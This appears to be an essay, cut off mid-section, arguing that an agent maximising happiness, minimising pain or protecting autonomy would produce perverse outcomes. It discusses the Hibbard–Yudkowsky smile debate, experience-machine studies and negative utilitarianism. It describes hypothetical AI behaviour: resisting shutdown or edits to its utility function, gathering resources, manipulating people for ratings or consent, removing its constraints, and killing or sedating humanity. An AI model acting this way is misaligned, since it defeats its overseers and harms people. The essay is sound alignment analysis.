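# Why a powerful agent should not maximise a simple sum of human values

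## What does it mean to give an agent a utility function?

A utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome, and the agent prefers outcomes with higher numbers. Economists and philosophers use utility functions to describe and judge choices. People who worry about very capable AI use them to ask what a machine would do if its designers could write down its goals. A common suggestion is to choose a few things that make human lives go well, such as happiness, freedom from pain and autonomy (roughly, people's control over their own lives), measure them, add them up over everybody, and build the agent to make the total as large as possible. That total is an aggregate, a single number that combines several values, or the welfare of several people, usually by adding.

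An agent seldom knows for sure what an action will lead to, so it also needs a way to score uncertain actions. The standard score is expected utility. Take each outcome the action might have, multiply its utility by its probability given that action, and add up the results:

EU(action) = Σ P(outcome given the action) × u(outcome)

A maximiser is an agent that always picks the action with the highest expected utility. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), maximising expected utility is the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, or how to choose means to whatever ends one has. The theory has serious rivals, and some of the problems they respond to appear below.

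### One choice, worked through

Suppose an agent can have 100 units of something for certain, or a 1% chance of 20,000 units and otherwise nothing. The expected value of the gamble is 0.01 × 20,000 = 200 units. If the agent's utility is the number of units, it takes the gamble, even though it has a 99% chance of getting nothing. If its utility is the square root of the number of units, the certain option has an expected utility of 10 and the gamble about 1.4, so it takes the 100 units. Both agents maximise expected utility, so neither choice is a mistake under the theory.

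The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on expected utility, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, gives an example from Daniel Bernoulli (1738). A rich man can sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for a lottery ticket with an even chance of winning 20,000 ducats or nothing, but a pauper can't, because each extra ducat matters less to someone who already has many. A curved utility function represents this difference.

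With money, then, caution is easy to build in. It is harder when the units are happiness and the designers have defined utility as total happiness, because that definition makes the line straight. Such an agent has to stake the certain 100 on the 1% chance, even when the stake is everybody's happiness. A total with no ceiling also leads to the St. Petersburg paradox. In this game, a fair coin is flipped until it lands heads, and the payout is 2 units if that happens on the first flip, 4 on the second, 8 on the third and so on. Each possible flip adds 1 to the expected total, so the expected total is infinite, and the agent should give up any finite amount of certain happiness for a single play. One way out, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to the philosopher Vann McGee, is to insist that utility has an upper bound, but a plain sum over an unlimited number of people doesn't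 have one.

### What von Neumann and Morgenstern proved

Why accept the rule at all? The best-known argument comes from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who published it in 1944. They considered an agent's preferences over lotteries, meaning lists of outcomes with a probability attached to each, and assumed four things:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
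- Transitivity: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- Continuity: if B falls between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: mixing both options with the same third lottery, at the same probability, never changes which one the agent prefers.

They proved from these that there is a utility function whose expected value the agent's choices always maximise. The proof also shows how to find it. The worst outcome has a utility of 0 and the best has a utility of 1. The utility of any outcome in between is the probability at which the agent would find a gamble between the best and worst outcomes exactly as good, where this is the probability of getting the best. In the example above, if an agent is indifferent between 100 units for certain and a 5% chance of 20,000, then 100 units have a utility of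 0.05. The 1% gamble has an expected utility of 0.01, so the agent keeps its 100 units.

The numbers in a utility function are unique except for the choice of zero point and unit, like temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit. The relative sizes of the gaps between them affect what the agent chooses, so designers could rank every outcome correctly and still build an agent that does the wrong thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows this with an umbrella and a 60% chance of rain. If getting wet scores 0, staying dry while carrying an umbrella scores 5, and staying dry with free hands scores 10, then taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 4. If the scores are instead 2, 4 and 8, the order is the same, but taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has 4.4.

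The theorem has no bearing on what an agent ought to value. An agent can satisfy all four axioms whether it cares only about counting grains of sand or is devoted to helping others.

### Utility functions, rewards and descriptions of behaviour

The proposal to maximise human welfare assumes an agent that contains a utility function and acts on it. The agent predicts what each plan would lead to and carries out the plan that the function scores highest. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) explicitly describe a future architecture of this kind, whose utility function encodes value for states of affairs. They contrast it with the reinforcement learning agents of their day, whose only goal, they write, is to maximise expected reward.

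It is contentious to describe reward as a reinforcement learning system's goal. The reward is a number that the training process assigns after the system acts, and the process then adjusts the system to make highly rewarded behaviour more likely. Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that people mistake this number for the system's goal. He imagines a robot whose trainer presses a reward button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever processes were active inside the robot at the time, which were probably about rubbish and bins. The robot may therefore end up pursuing tidy rooms and have no interest in the button. Turner compares this to evolution, which selected for genetic fitness but produced creatures that mostly care about other things.

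Turner limits the claim to one family of training methods, model-free policy gradients. He grants that some textbook algorithms do converge on whatever maximises reward, under conditions he thinks no real-world agent will meet. *When is reward ever the optimization target* records an objection from the writer Gwern, who holds that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. The dispute is partly empirical and remains open. But both sides can agree that the reward a developer writes down is separate from the goal a trained system ends up with, and that developers have to check whether the two match.

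Today's language models fall on the reward side of this distinction. Developers train them to predict text and then adjust them with rewards, which often come from a reward model, a second network that predicts how people would rate an output. Developers don't give language models an explicit utility function, though researchers have begun to test whether the models' choices fit one anyway. The maximiser in the proposal is therefore an idealisation, and conclusions about it apply to trained systems only with further argument.

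An agent also "has" a utility function in a much weaker sense if one describes its behaviour, but this tells us almost nothing about the agent. Grace (2021) gives the example of a creature that just twitches on the ground. It perfectly maximises a function that returns 1 if it does whatever it in fact does, and 0 otherwise. She is restating an argument by the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, who used it against the idea that coherent preferences by themselves make a machine pursue goals. A reply, *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, accepts the logic but holds that Shah misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Shah's limited point seems right, and it means that the theorem alone does not show that a machine would be dangerous. But it does not make the welfare maximiser safer, because anyone who wants to build one has already decided that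 the agent should care about outcomes in the world.

### Adding across values and across people

To get a single number, the designers have to add across values, which requires exchange rates, such as how much pain an hour of freedom is worth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a monk who lives in self-denial with a libertine who enjoys himself, and says there may be no satisfactory answer to which life has more good in it. People make trades like this every day, so comparison is sometimes possible, but completeness requires an answer in every case, including the ones where nobody has one.

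A simple sum of human values also adds utilities across people, but von Neumann and Morgenstern's result leaves the unit of each person's scale arbitrary. Suppose policy X is worth 1 to Alice and 0 to Bob, while policy Y is worth 0 to Alice and 2 to Bob. Y has the higher sum. Multiplying Alice's numbers by three doesn't change her preferences, but now X has the higher sum, 3 to 2. A sum across people is therefore meaningless until someone decides how their scales compare.

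One might try to make Alice's and Bob's utilities comparable by returning to an older meaning of the word. Decision theorists today usually use "utility" to mean a measure of preference, but for the classical utilitarians Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick, it meant pleasure or happiness. If pleasure comes in real amounts, Alice's and Bob's amounts may be comparable. But someone would still have to find the common unit and measure it, and the theorem would no longer support the project, because it concerns preferences. The argument "Rational agents maximise utility, so a rational machine should maximise human happiness" relies on confusing the two meanings.

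### Why simple principles attract people

A utility function can be as complex as its author likes, with any number of terms. In *Fake Utility Functions*, Yudkowsky (2007), an early writer on AI risk, tries to explain why people keep proposing simple ones. He reports repeatedly meeting people who believed they had found the one principle a superintelligence needs. He thinks they propose an answer before they have understood the problem. He also blames himself a little, because he had called an AI's top-level objective its "supergoal", which led some people to look for the grandest goal imaginable.

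Yudkowsky finds the main mistake in how people defend a principle such as "maximise complexity". When asked about a mother's love for her child, someone who proposes this principle answers that parent-child relationships are complex, so the machine will encourage them. Yudkowsky objects that a machine really maximising complexity would keep looking for something more complex. The proposer also defends complexity by saying it would bring about love, which shows that the proposer values love. For the argument to work, the proposer would have to claim that love is good only because it is complex, and hardly anyone wants to say that.

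This diagnosis rests on anecdote and doesn't refute a simple theory of value. A committed hedonist will readily say that love matters only for the pleasure in it. A commenter on the post made a related suggestion, that people try to compress their morality into a few stated values and, where these conflict with their own judgements, often change the judgements. That seems reasonable advice for a person, who can still revise the stated values after recoiling from them, but a maximiser just acts on the values it has.

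Yudkowsky also warns that leaving out a single value could be disastrous even if all the others are included. His example is a machine that pursues everything people want for themselves except control over their own lives, as in Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands". A list that includes autonomy avoids that failure, but it could still lack some other value. This is hard to know because the list's author would have left that value out without noticing.

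### Writing happiness in code

A utility function is hard to write down even if it covers only one human value. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) considers a programmer who wants utility to be proportional to the amount of happiness a possible world contains. "Computer languages do not contain terms such as 'happiness' as primitives," he writes, so the programmer must define the word. A paraphrase such as "enjoyment of the potentialities inherent in our human nature" only replaces one undefined term with several. The definition has to end in things the program can compute, ultimately mathematical operations and the contents of memory registers. Justice, freedom and democracy are no easier to define.

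Bostrom wrote this before language models could discuss happiness fluently, but they have not removed the problem. A developer could now train a network to read descriptions of lives and score them for happiness. That would meet his requirement, since the definition would end in the network's weights, which are numbers in memory. But the score would be a proxy, a measurable quantity the agent is given in place of what its designers want. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (2022) treats learning an approximation of the true reward as one response to the difficulty of specifying it, and warns that optimising the approximation can be dangerous, for instance because it overlooks side effects. A strong optimiser may find cases where the score does not match happiness, which is how perverse instantiation arises. In perverse instantiation, the agent meets the stated goal in a way its designers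 did not intend and would reject.

A machine clever enough to be dangerous would probably know what its designers meant, but knowing this doesn't give it a reason to act on it. Bostrom (2012) argues more generally in *The Superintelligent Will* that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, which he calls the orthogonality thesis. He defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and reasoning from ends to means, so the thesis can hold even if there are moral truths that a fully rational being would obey. He adds caveats, such as that a very dim system couldn't hold a very complicated goal. He claims only that the combinations are possible, which leaves open how likely each one is in practice.

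Bostrom's companion claim, the instrumental convergence thesis, is that a wide range of final goals make the same intermediate goals useful. An agent that wants to raise human happiness over the next century can do more if it still exists next year, so it has a reason to avoid being switched off even if it places no value on its own survival. It also has a reason to acquire energy, materials and computing power, which help with nearly any large task. And it has a reason to keep its makers from editing its utility function, because a successor with different goals would produce less happiness as the current function defines it. Bostrom allows for exceptions, such as an agent that changes its goals to win the trust of others, but these offer little reassurance to designers who discover, after switching the agent on, that they have defined happiness badly.

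## What would an agent do that maximised happiness or minimised pain?

Suppose the designers settle on a definition of happiness that a computer can evaluate. The agent then uses its resources to get the highest total score, and supporting humans may be an inefficient way to do that. Say a contented human life uses 1,000 units of resources and scores 10, while a device that also meets the definition uses 1 unit and scores 10. With a million units, the agent can support 1,000 contented humans for a total of 10,000, or build a million devices for a total of 10 million. If the designers count only existing humans, the agent can't raise the total by adding more, so it looks for the most reliable way to keep each person at the top of the scale. Good jobs and loving families aren't enough, because people who have them still have bad days.

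### Three ways to measure happiness

A camera and a trained classifier can easily read facial expressions. The easiest thing to make that passes for a smiling face is probably a picture or a model of one, so an agent that counts every smiling face would make as many of those as it could. If only living human faces count, it can fix their muscles in place. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom illustrates perverse instantiation with an agent that paralyses people's faces into permanent grins to make them smile, and then one that puts electrodes into the pleasure centres of their brains to make them happy.

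Self-report, the usual method in surveys, can pick up feelings that people don't show on their faces. Each person rates their happiness from 0 to 10, and the agent maximises the total. But the agent can get a 10 by threatening people, drugging them or entering the 10 itself. Yampolskiy, in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, warns that intelligent machines may find they can raise their rewards by manipulating the people they serve, psychologically or physically. Requiring sincere answers would rule out threats and forgery, but the agent could still change what people believe about their lives, or lower their expectations until they would rate any life a 10.

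A brain measure gets closer to the hedonic state itself, meaning how pleasant or unpleasant an experience is. Muehlhauser and Helm describe research suggesting that brain regions called hedonic hotspots add a "pleasure gloss" to other sensations, rather than producing pleasure as a separate sensation. An agent that maximised this gloss in humans could use drugs or surgery to add it to everything they feel, or rebuild their brains to add it to one experience that is easy to supply, such as lying motionless on the ground. Under a broader definition that counted any reward signal, the agent wouldn't need humans. It would fill its surroundings with trillions of tiny digital minds, each with its signal set to the highest number it can hold.

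Someone would also have to choose which brain signal the agent maximises. *Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone* collects evidence that wanting and liking have separate, though overlapping, neural pathways. Mice with raised dopamine work harder for sweet food but show no stronger signs of enjoying it. Parkinson's patients, who have lost many of their dopamine neurons, enjoy chocolate milk as much as other people do. So an agent that maximised dopamine activity could produce creatures that want things intensely but enjoy them very little.

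The same distinction makes one experiment harder to interpret. In the 1950s, James Olds and Peter Milner let rats press a lever that sent current into their brains' reward areas. Yampolskiy reports that the rats crossed an electrified grid to reach the lever, gave up food, water and sleep for it, and died early. This shows that direct stimulation can displace everything else an animal does, but not how much the rats liked it.

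One advantage of the brain measure is that a world of tiny minds might contain an enormous amount of pleasure, if the designers have identified pleasure correctly and the minds are conscious. A world full of mannequins or forged survey answers might contain no happiness at all. A hedonist can therefore accept the tiny minds and still reject the mannequins.

### Hibbard's smile proposal

Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, proposed an early plan to build machines around outward signs of happiness. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) wanted to give machines emotions instead of laws, above all "unconditional love for all humans". Relatively simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Designers would then hard-wire the result into more intelligent machines as their innate values,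 so that human happiness reinforced their behaviour and unhappiness discouraged it. The machines would also learn to predict future happiness, and these predictions would count as values too. Hibbard explains in *Emotions Versus Laws as the Keys to the Ethical Design* that he distrusted laws because constraining such a machine with them would be like defining its behaviour with a fixed set of expert-system rules.

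Yudkowsky objected on a mailing list in 2003 that a euphoria drug would satisfy the goal of maximising human happiness, and so would quintillions of tiny mannequins. The design would appear to work only while the AI lacked the power to replace people. Hibbard (2003), in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, answered that an intelligent mind builds a model of the world rather than just reacting to immediate stimuli, and that its model would equate human happiness with a loving family, freedom, friends and meaningful work. A baby starts with simple values about warmth and milk and grows up to love its mother. Hibbard added that he loves to hear happiness in his wife's voice, but it never occurs to him to drug her or replace her with a doll and a tape recording.

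But a better model of the world also reveals better ways to produce smiles. An agent may learn that families make people smile and that drugs do so more dependably. Hibbard already cares about his wife as well as the sound of her voice, so he doesn't drug her. The machine may lack that further concern. Hibbard fairly replied that Yudkowsky's argument works against any definition of value grounded in things a machine can observe, and that a definition without such grounding lets designers read into it whatever they like.

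The argument resumed in 2006, when Yudkowsky circulated a draft chapter suggesting that Hibbard's machine might tile the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. In *Re: Two draft papers*, Hibbard (2006) protested that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser that was more accurate than a human and that no smiley would fool. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) accused Yudkowsky of contradicting himself by describing an AI clever enough to control a galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley from a face.

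Yudkowsky (2006), in *Re: Two draft papers*, replied that nobody hands the AI its code to check for mistakes: "The AI *is* the code." An agent can know every difference between a molecular smiley and a human face and still ignore it if the part that scores its plans gives both the top score. The problem is worse because the AI can't make molecular smileys during training, so nobody has occasion to mark one as wrong. Once it can make them, a few programmers' frowns lower its score far less than a vast number of smileys raise it.

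Hibbard could still demand an accurate scorer. In *Magical Categories*, written two years later, Yudkowsky argues that training examples can't guarantee one. Suppose a system is trained on examples of smiles and examples of frowns, cats, boats and cars. A rule that counts molecular smileys as smiles fits these examples perfectly, and so does a rule that excludes them. There are 2^65,536 possible 256-by-256-pixel black-and-white images, and 2^(2^65,536) ways to sort them into smiles and everything else. Which rule the system learns depends on how it generalises. Yudkowsky illustrates the danger with a story, which he admits may not be true, about a network that the US Army trained to spot camouflaged tanks. It classified all 100 held-out photographs correctly but failed in the Pentagon's own tests, because it had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones.

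Hibbard is surely right that designers can train a classifier to reject smileys once somebody has thought of them. Yudkowsky makes a more damaging objection. Even if the classifier counted exactly the expressions Hibbard would call smiles, the agent would take people's faces, wire them into permanent smiles and start making copies. Better recognition couldn't prevent this, because the smiles would be real.

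By then Hibbard had revised the design. In his 2004 version, one set of learning processes would recognise humans and their happiness, reinforced by those humans' agreement, and another would learn how to behave. Yudkowsky saw no relevant difference, because an agent that needs people to agree that something is happiness can mass-produce the agreement. In another message in the 2006 thread, he pictured this agreement as tiny speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!"

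The smiley galaxy is doubtful as a forecast because, on Turner's account of reward, a system that designers reinforce with smiles may end up pursuing something else. The example is more useful for showing which outcome would score highest on the written objective.

Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, concedes that his first proposal might lead AI to alter humans so that they express more happiness. The book goes further than a better smile detector and changes whose judgement counts, and when. In the version he rejects, the agent estimates how people in a possible future would rate that future, which gives it a reason to change the people. In the version he adopts, a model of each person as they are now explores a simulation of the future and rates it from 0 to 1. The agent maximises the average:

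U(future) = (1/n) Σ rating of the future by person i, as person i is today

The agent can't raise its rating by altering people later, because the rating comes from their present selves. If people today would be horrified to see everyone grinning on an operating table, that future gets a low rating. Hibbard also limits the raters to people who exist now, so the agent gains nothing by creating people who are easier to please.

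This is a large improvement and answers the face-wiring objection, but the agent now maximises how good a future looks to simulated visitors. Hibbard admits that visualising a life is less accurate than living it, though he thinks people would reliably give a catastrophe a low rating. He also accepts that values change and that machines serving outdated values for ever would be a catastrophe, so he has the agent relearn them periodically. By then, however, the agent will have influenced the lives of the people whose values it learns.

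### Do people want more than pleasant states?

Suppose a brain measure works and the agent does produce pleasure. Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) gives the best-known argument that people would still be missing something. He imagines a machine that can give you any experience you like. You float in a tank with electrodes in your brain, believing that you are writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick expects you to refuse to plug in for life. If pleasant experience were all that mattered, you would have no reason to refuse, so something else must matter too. He suggests that people want to do certain things as well as have the experience of doing them, and want to be a certain kind of person, which somebody floating in a tank is not.

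*Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone* uses a starker version, in which the machine gives you maximal pleasure for an abnormally long life while you travel through deep space, where no one can interfere. In *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*, Yudkowsky makes the related point that he values freedom. He would care whether people reached a good state through their own efforts or because a puppet master arranged it, even if they never found out.

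But people might refuse the machine for other reasons. They may doubt that it would work, worry about their children or just dislike giving up the life they have, which is status quo bias. Felipe De Brigard tested for this bias in *If You Like It, Does It Matter if It's Real?* (2010) by reversing the story. He asked students to imagine being told that, by mistake, they have been in an experience machine all along. They can stay, with no memory of the conversation, or leave for their real lives.

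De Brigard varied what the visitor said about real life. When it was life in a maximum-security prison, 87% chose to stay in the machine. When it was life as a multimillionaire artist in Monaco, 50% stayed, and when the visitor said nothing about it, 46% stayed. If contact with reality mattered as much as Nozick thought, one would expect nearly everyone outside the prison group to leave.

Dan Weijers, in *Nozick's Experience Machine Is Dead, Long Live the Experience Machine!* (2014), found that 84% of participants turned down an offer close to Nozick's original. He then tried to remove as much bias as he could with a scenario in which participants chose for a stranger, and neither the machine nor reality was the stranger's status quo. Their choices split 55% to 45%, and Weijers concluded that his scenario gives no strong evidence for or against the view that only mental states matter to well-being.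 The type of device also seems to matter. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven, in *Nozick's Experience Machine: An Empirical Study* (2018), found that 29% would connect to a machine, but 53% would take a pill with similar effects.

These results weaken Nozick's argument but don't establish hedonism. Someone who stays in De Brigard's machine may do so because they are attached to the friends and projects they have known there, and so care about something besides pleasure. The people in these studies were also choosing a whole simulated life. None of them chose to lie on the ground feeling constant pleasure, which takes far fewer resources to supply and is what the maximiser would offer.

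A hedonist can also reply that surveys can't settle the question, because what people want and what is good for them may differ, and a person who refuses the machine may be making a mistake. People evolved to care about the real world for reasons that had nothing to do with their well-being. A commenter on *Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone* adds that people are poor judges of what they would do, and predicts that if the machine existed, the streets would be empty. To the hedonist, the tiny minds are a good outcome, and people recoil from them because they seem strange.

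That position is consistent, but acting on it would risk a great deal on one contested theory, because the agent wouldn't give anyone the choice. Even in the experiments most favourable to the machine, apart from the one where reality is a prison, nearly half or more of the participants preferred something else.

Designers might switch from pleasure to the satisfaction of desires, since this at least respects people who want to live in the real world. Muehlhauser and Helm think a powerful optimiser would then change people's desires. A person's preferences are often inconsistent and can conflict with other people's, so no world satisfies them all. It may be easier to rewire everyone to want only to lie quietly on the ground, and then satisfy that desire.

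### What an agent would do about pain

Many people who doubt that happiness is the only good still think that relieving misery should come first. Karl Popper argued in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) that suffering and happiness are not morally symmetrical. He thought that people who are suffering have a direct claim to help, while people who are doing well have no similar claim to be made happier. He therefore preferred to minimise avoidable suffering for everyone. This is modest advice for a government, and it seems a natural choice for a cautious designer of an agent.

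As an objective for a maximiser, it is not modest. Give every being's pain at every future moment a number, which is zero if the being feels none, and add up the numbers:

S = Σ over beings Σ over moments (intensity of pain)

No term can be negative, so S can't fall below zero. It is zero in a world where nothing can feel pain. It would also be zero in a world full of people who never suffered, but a single headache would raise it. An agent that minimises expected suffering must count the chance of that headache, so it will prefer the world where nothing can feel pain unless it is certain that nobody in the other world will ever suffer. Happiness can't offset any suffering because it isn't in the formula.

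The philosopher R. N. Smart raised this objection in *Negative Utilitarianism* (1958), a two-page reply to Popper. He imagined a ruler with a weapon that could destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. Everyone alive will suffer at least a little before they die naturally, so using the weapon is certain to reduce suffering. A negative utilitarian, whose only aim is to minimise suffering, would have to say that the ruler has a duty to use it. Smart thought that using it would obviously be wicked. Muehlhauser and Helm conclude that a machine designed to minimise human suffering would also kill all humans, because there is no human suffering without humans.

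Douglas Lenat's Eurisko, an AI program from the late 1970s, provides a small and harmless parallel. Eurisko could change its own rules for judging what was worth doing. Yampolskiy recounts that it sometimes rated making no errors as highly as making discoveries, and then found that it could meet this goal by doing nothing for the rest of the night. When a score counts only bad events, the easiest way to get a perfect score is to stop the activity in which they occur.

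### Trying to repair the pain objective

One repair is to count only a fixed list of people now alive, so that the agent has no reason to prevent future births. This doesn't protect the people on the list, because killing them painlessly would reduce their future pain to zero. The agent would also be indifferent to children born later, and could let them suffer to spare someone on the list a toothache. Hibbard's fixed list is useful in his own design because his agent seeks high ratings from the people on it, whereas an agent that minimises pain can achieve its goal by killing them.

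Minimising average pain wouldn't lead the agent to kill everyone, because an empty world has no average, but it could lead the agent to kill almost everyone. Suppose three people have future pain of 2, 4 and 9, an average of 5. If the agent painlessly kills the third person and stops counting them, the average falls to 3. If it kills the second as well, the average falls to 2. Removing anyone who suffers more than average always lowers the average. If the average instead covers everyone who ever lives, the dead still count, but killing them lowers the average by cutting short their pain. The agent could also leave all three people alone and create 297 creatures that can't feel pain. This would lower the average from 5 to 0.05 without improving anyone's life.

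Hibbard noticed the first of these problems in his own averages. If designers drop dead people from the calculation, he writes, the agent may bring about the deaths of those who give low ratings. He therefore keeps the dead in the calculation and rates them zero, the worst possible score on his scale. For a pain objective, zero is the best possible score, so the equivalent repair is to treat death as maximum pain. The agent then has a strong reason to keep people alive, including people in agony who want to die, because it counts nothing they could go through as worse than death.

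If the designers forbade killing outright, the agent could still sterilise everyone and wait, or withhold treatment from the sick, since neither is obviously killing. A broader rule against causing deaths would be hard to obey, because almost any large action, such as building a road, changes who dies and when. Hibbard observes that an agent maximising utility subject to constraints will act to remove them unless its design prevents this. Even an agent that kept everyone alive and allowed births could bring total pain close to zero by putting the entire population under permanent anaesthesia.

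A ban on sedation would also rule out painless surgery, so the designers will want to allow sedation, perhaps whenever it relieves pain. But nearly everyone has some pain to relieve, now or later, and the objective gives the agent no reason to wake them up. If the designers limit sedation to twelve hours, the agent can give a second dose. If they allow it only during operations, the agent has a reason to operate, and one operation could remove the capacity for pain altogether. People born without that capacity injure themselves badly because nothing warns them to stop, and the agent would have no reason to prevent such injuries because they wouldn't hurt.

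Designers could also require the patient's consent, which would protect the patient if the agent had to take a refusal as final. But a pain minimiser treats a refusal as an obstacle to reducing pain, and it may be able to get consent through pressure, selective information or drugs. To rule these out, the designers would need to define what makes a choice a person's own, which they can't do using the pain score alone.

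### Replies from negative utilitarians

Some negative utilitarians accept Smart's conclusion. They argue that if everybody died instantly and painlessly, nobody would be worse off, because nobody would be left to miss the life they had lost. Most people find this hard to believe, but it is a coherent view. Others reply that Smart's weapon doesn't exist, and that a real attempt to destroy the world would probably fail and cause terrible suffering. On their view, a negative utilitarian should oppose any such attempt and work on medicine instead.

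This practical reply is a good one for human beings but much weaker for a very capable agent, because it depends on the attempt being likely to fail. Suppose the world will otherwise contain 1,000 units of suffering. An attempt to end it causes 10 units whatever happens, and has a 10% chance of failing, in which case the original 1,000 units remain and the aftermath adds another 50. The expected suffering from the attempt is 10 + 0.1 × 1,050 = 115 units, so the agent should go ahead. With a 99% chance of failure, the figure is about 1,050 and the agent should hold back, so the reply protects people only while the agent lacks the skill to succeed.

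A softer version of the theory also counts happiness, but gives each unit of pain k times as much weight. A future with 1,000 units of happiness and 200 of pain is worth keeping if k is below 5 and worth ending if k is above 5. This version avoids Smart's objection in some worlds, but it makes everyone's survival depend on k and on the accuracy of both totals.

An agent might instead minimise frustrated preferences. Nearly everyone wants to go on living, so killing everyone would add a large amount of frustration. But it would do so only once, and it would prevent all the frustrations of every later generation. If there would otherwise be thousands of those generations, the frustration it adds may well be less than the total it prevents.

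Simon Knutsson's *The World Destruction Argument* (2021) replies to Smart's objection by arguing that classical utilitarianism, the view that one should maximise happiness minus suffering, faces a parallel objection that is at least as persuasive. This matters because people often use Smart's objection as a reason to prefer classical utilitarianism. Knutsson argues that classical utilitarianism too would require someone to kill everybody if this raised the total, for instance by making room for happier beings, even if the existing people live in a paradise and the gain is slight. A classical utilitarian would also have to end the world if its future contained more suffering than happiness.

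A classical utilitarian might answer that the killing in the replacement case at least brings about something good, whereas Smart's ruler leaves nothing behind. The outcomes do seem to differ in this way, but the people killed lose just as much in either case. Knutsson seems right that the objection can't decide between the two theories. It can still count against both, and someone who thinks there are limits on what one may do to people for the sake of a better total can consistently reject both. Knutsson's argument also means that the designers could not stop the agent from killing everyone just by adding happiness to the pain objective.

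The table sets out the repairs for happiness and pain. Each cheapest optimum assumes an agent capable enough to reach it.

| Objective | Cheapest optimum | Patch | Next failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most smiles | Tiny models of smiling faces | Count only living human faces | Faces fixed in a permanent smile |
| Highest self-reported happiness | Threats, drugs or forged answers | Count only sincere answers | People with altered beliefs or very low expectations |
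| Most pleasure in brains | Tiny minds repeating one experience | Count only existing humans | Motionless humans under constant stimulation |
| Most satisfied desires | People who want only to lie still | Let people as they are today rate the future | Futures that look better to visitors than they are to live in |
| Least total pain | A world where nothing can feel | Count only people now alive | Painless death for everyone on the list |
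| Least average pain | Death for the worst off, or many added beings that feel nothing | Forbid killing | Sterilisation, or permanent sedation |
| Least total pain, without killing | Permanent sedation | Allow sedation only with consent | Consent obtained by pressure or manipulation |

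## Can autonomy be measured and put into the objective?

To stop a pain minimiser from manufacturing consent, its designers have to specify what makes a choice a person's own. They might add autonomy to the objective, so that the agent scores lower whenever it pressures or deceives people. But autonomy has at least three meanings, and an agent would behave differently under each.

Suppose Ana lives in a valley with one employer. Nobody tells her how to live, but her only options are to take the job or move away from her family. Now suppose her father finds her ten good jobs and forbids her to look at any others. She has plenty of options, but he doesn't leave her alone. Or suppose she has the ten jobs and her father doesn't interfere, but a cult has spent years persuading her that she deserves only the worst one. Then she doesn't govern herself, if governing oneself means acting on beliefs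 and values that one would still stand by after learning where they came from. A nun who knowingly took a vow of obedience may govern herself even though she has few options and takes orders from a superior.

An agent that has to ensure people are left alone would minimise the number of interferences, which is zero in a world without people, just as total pain is. If it must also keep people alive, it can interfere with each person once, by moving them into a separate sealed house where nobody will interfere with them again. An agent that maximises options will create as many as it can, whether or not anybody wants them. To measure self-government, an agent would need a test that separates teaching from indoctrination and advice from manipulation. Philosophers don't agree on such a test, let alone one that a program could apply.

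Economists and computer scientists have mostly measured options. In *Freedom*, a lecture on ranking sets of options, the economist Ryan (2012) acknowledges that he takes the possible alternatives as given and so ignores "negative freedoms", meaning freedom from interference.

### Preventing violations and refusing to commit them

Robert Nozick distinguished two ways to care about people's right to be left alone. An agent can try to minimise violations by anyone, or it can refuse to commit any itself. Suppose a gang is about to lock five people in a cellar, and an agent can stop it only by locking up the gang leader's innocent sister until he gives in. An agent that minimises violations would lock her up, because one imprisonment is fewer than five. Nozick called this approach a "utilitarianism of rights". He preferred to treat rights as side constraints, which limit what an agent may do,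 however much good breaking them would do. Under a side constraint against imprisoning innocent people, the agent has to leave the sister alone and look for another way to help the five.

The Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2022) recounts Nozick's own example of violating an innocent person's rights to prevent a mob rampage that would violate many more. Pomona College's *Nozick on Rights* describes a sheriff who can execute one innocent person to prevent a riot that would kill ten. Nozick would reject both acts because each person is an end, not a tool for other people's purposes. Maximising total respect for persons doesn't solve the problem, since the agent would still be using one person as a tool, now to increase respect for others.

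The obvious objection to side constraints is that anyone who thinks imprisonment is terrible should want less of it. The five in the cellar could fairly complain that they suffer so that the agent can avoid doing wrong itself. Side constraints also get harder to defend as the number of people who could be saved rises. *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (2011) argues that Nozick slides from claims that hold "to some extent" to claims that hold "entirely". One could agree that an agent may not use one person to save five, and still think that it may do so to save a city. Nozick left open whether constraints may be broken to prevent a catastrophe. Allowing this seems the most plausible position, but designers who adopted it would have to choose a threshold, and the agent would use its own forecasts to decide when events had reached it.

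A programmer could try to turn the constraint into a number by giving the agent a huge penalty for each imprisonment it commits itself. The gang's crimes then add no penalty, so the agent leaves the sister alone. But it would still lock up one person today to avoid having to lock up five next week, and a constraint forbids this too, as the lecture slides *Nozick on Rights* (2019) point out. Penalising only the violations that the agent commits right now prevents this. However, the agent then has no reason today to care what it does next week, and may start a plan that ends in a violation.

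Uncertainty makes it harder to protect autonomy with a penalty. If the penalty for violating autonomy is infinite, the agent can't call a lift for someone, because there is a tiny chance that the lift will trap them. If the penalty is finite, a large enough benefit outweighs it. Side constraints are therefore awkward to express as a term in a sum, and an objective that only counts violations leaves them out.

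### Counting options

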